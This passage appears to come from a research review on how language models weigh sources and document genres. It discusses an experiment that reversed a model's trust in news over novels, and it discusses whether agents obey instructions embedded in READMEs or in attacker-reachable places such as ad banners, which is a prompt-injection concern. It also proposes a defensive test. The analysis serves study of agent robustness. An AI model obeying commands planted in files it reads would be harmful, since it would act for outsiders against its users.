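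Removing epistemic deference would also have a drawback, because a model with no preference between newspapers and novels would learn a birthplace as readily from a story as from a news report. Li and colleagues measured only which style the model favored after training, so their experiment doesn't show how removing the preference would affect its accuracy on real questions. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good but think no single ranking of sources is right in every context. Developers would therefore have to decide when each source deserves trust, as well as how strongly the model should prefer it.

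### Whether anyone has trained on genre

Li and colleagues' experiment comes closest to showing that training can change which genres a model believes, because training reversed the model's preference between newspapers and novels. The experiment covered only one small model and short biographies of invented people.

None of these studies measured how training changes whether a model obeys the same command in different kinds of document. Chen and colleagues' README is a single case. *AgentDyn* puts its attacks in places an outsider could reach, such as advertising banners, and its helpful instructions elsewhere, so the content of the instructions varies with their location. None of the methods has results for licenses, policy pages or docstrings.

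A direct test would measure the genre effect before and after training, with the same commands in every document. The training examples would have to include READMEs with setup steps the agent should follow, READMEs with commands it should refuse, and equally useful instructions in less official files. Otherwise the model could learn to obey or ignore every README. The experiment should also include an agent that hasn't had this training but is given a written rule about which file takes precedence, because when an instruction file contradicted the code, a single sentence was enough to reverse which one agents followed.
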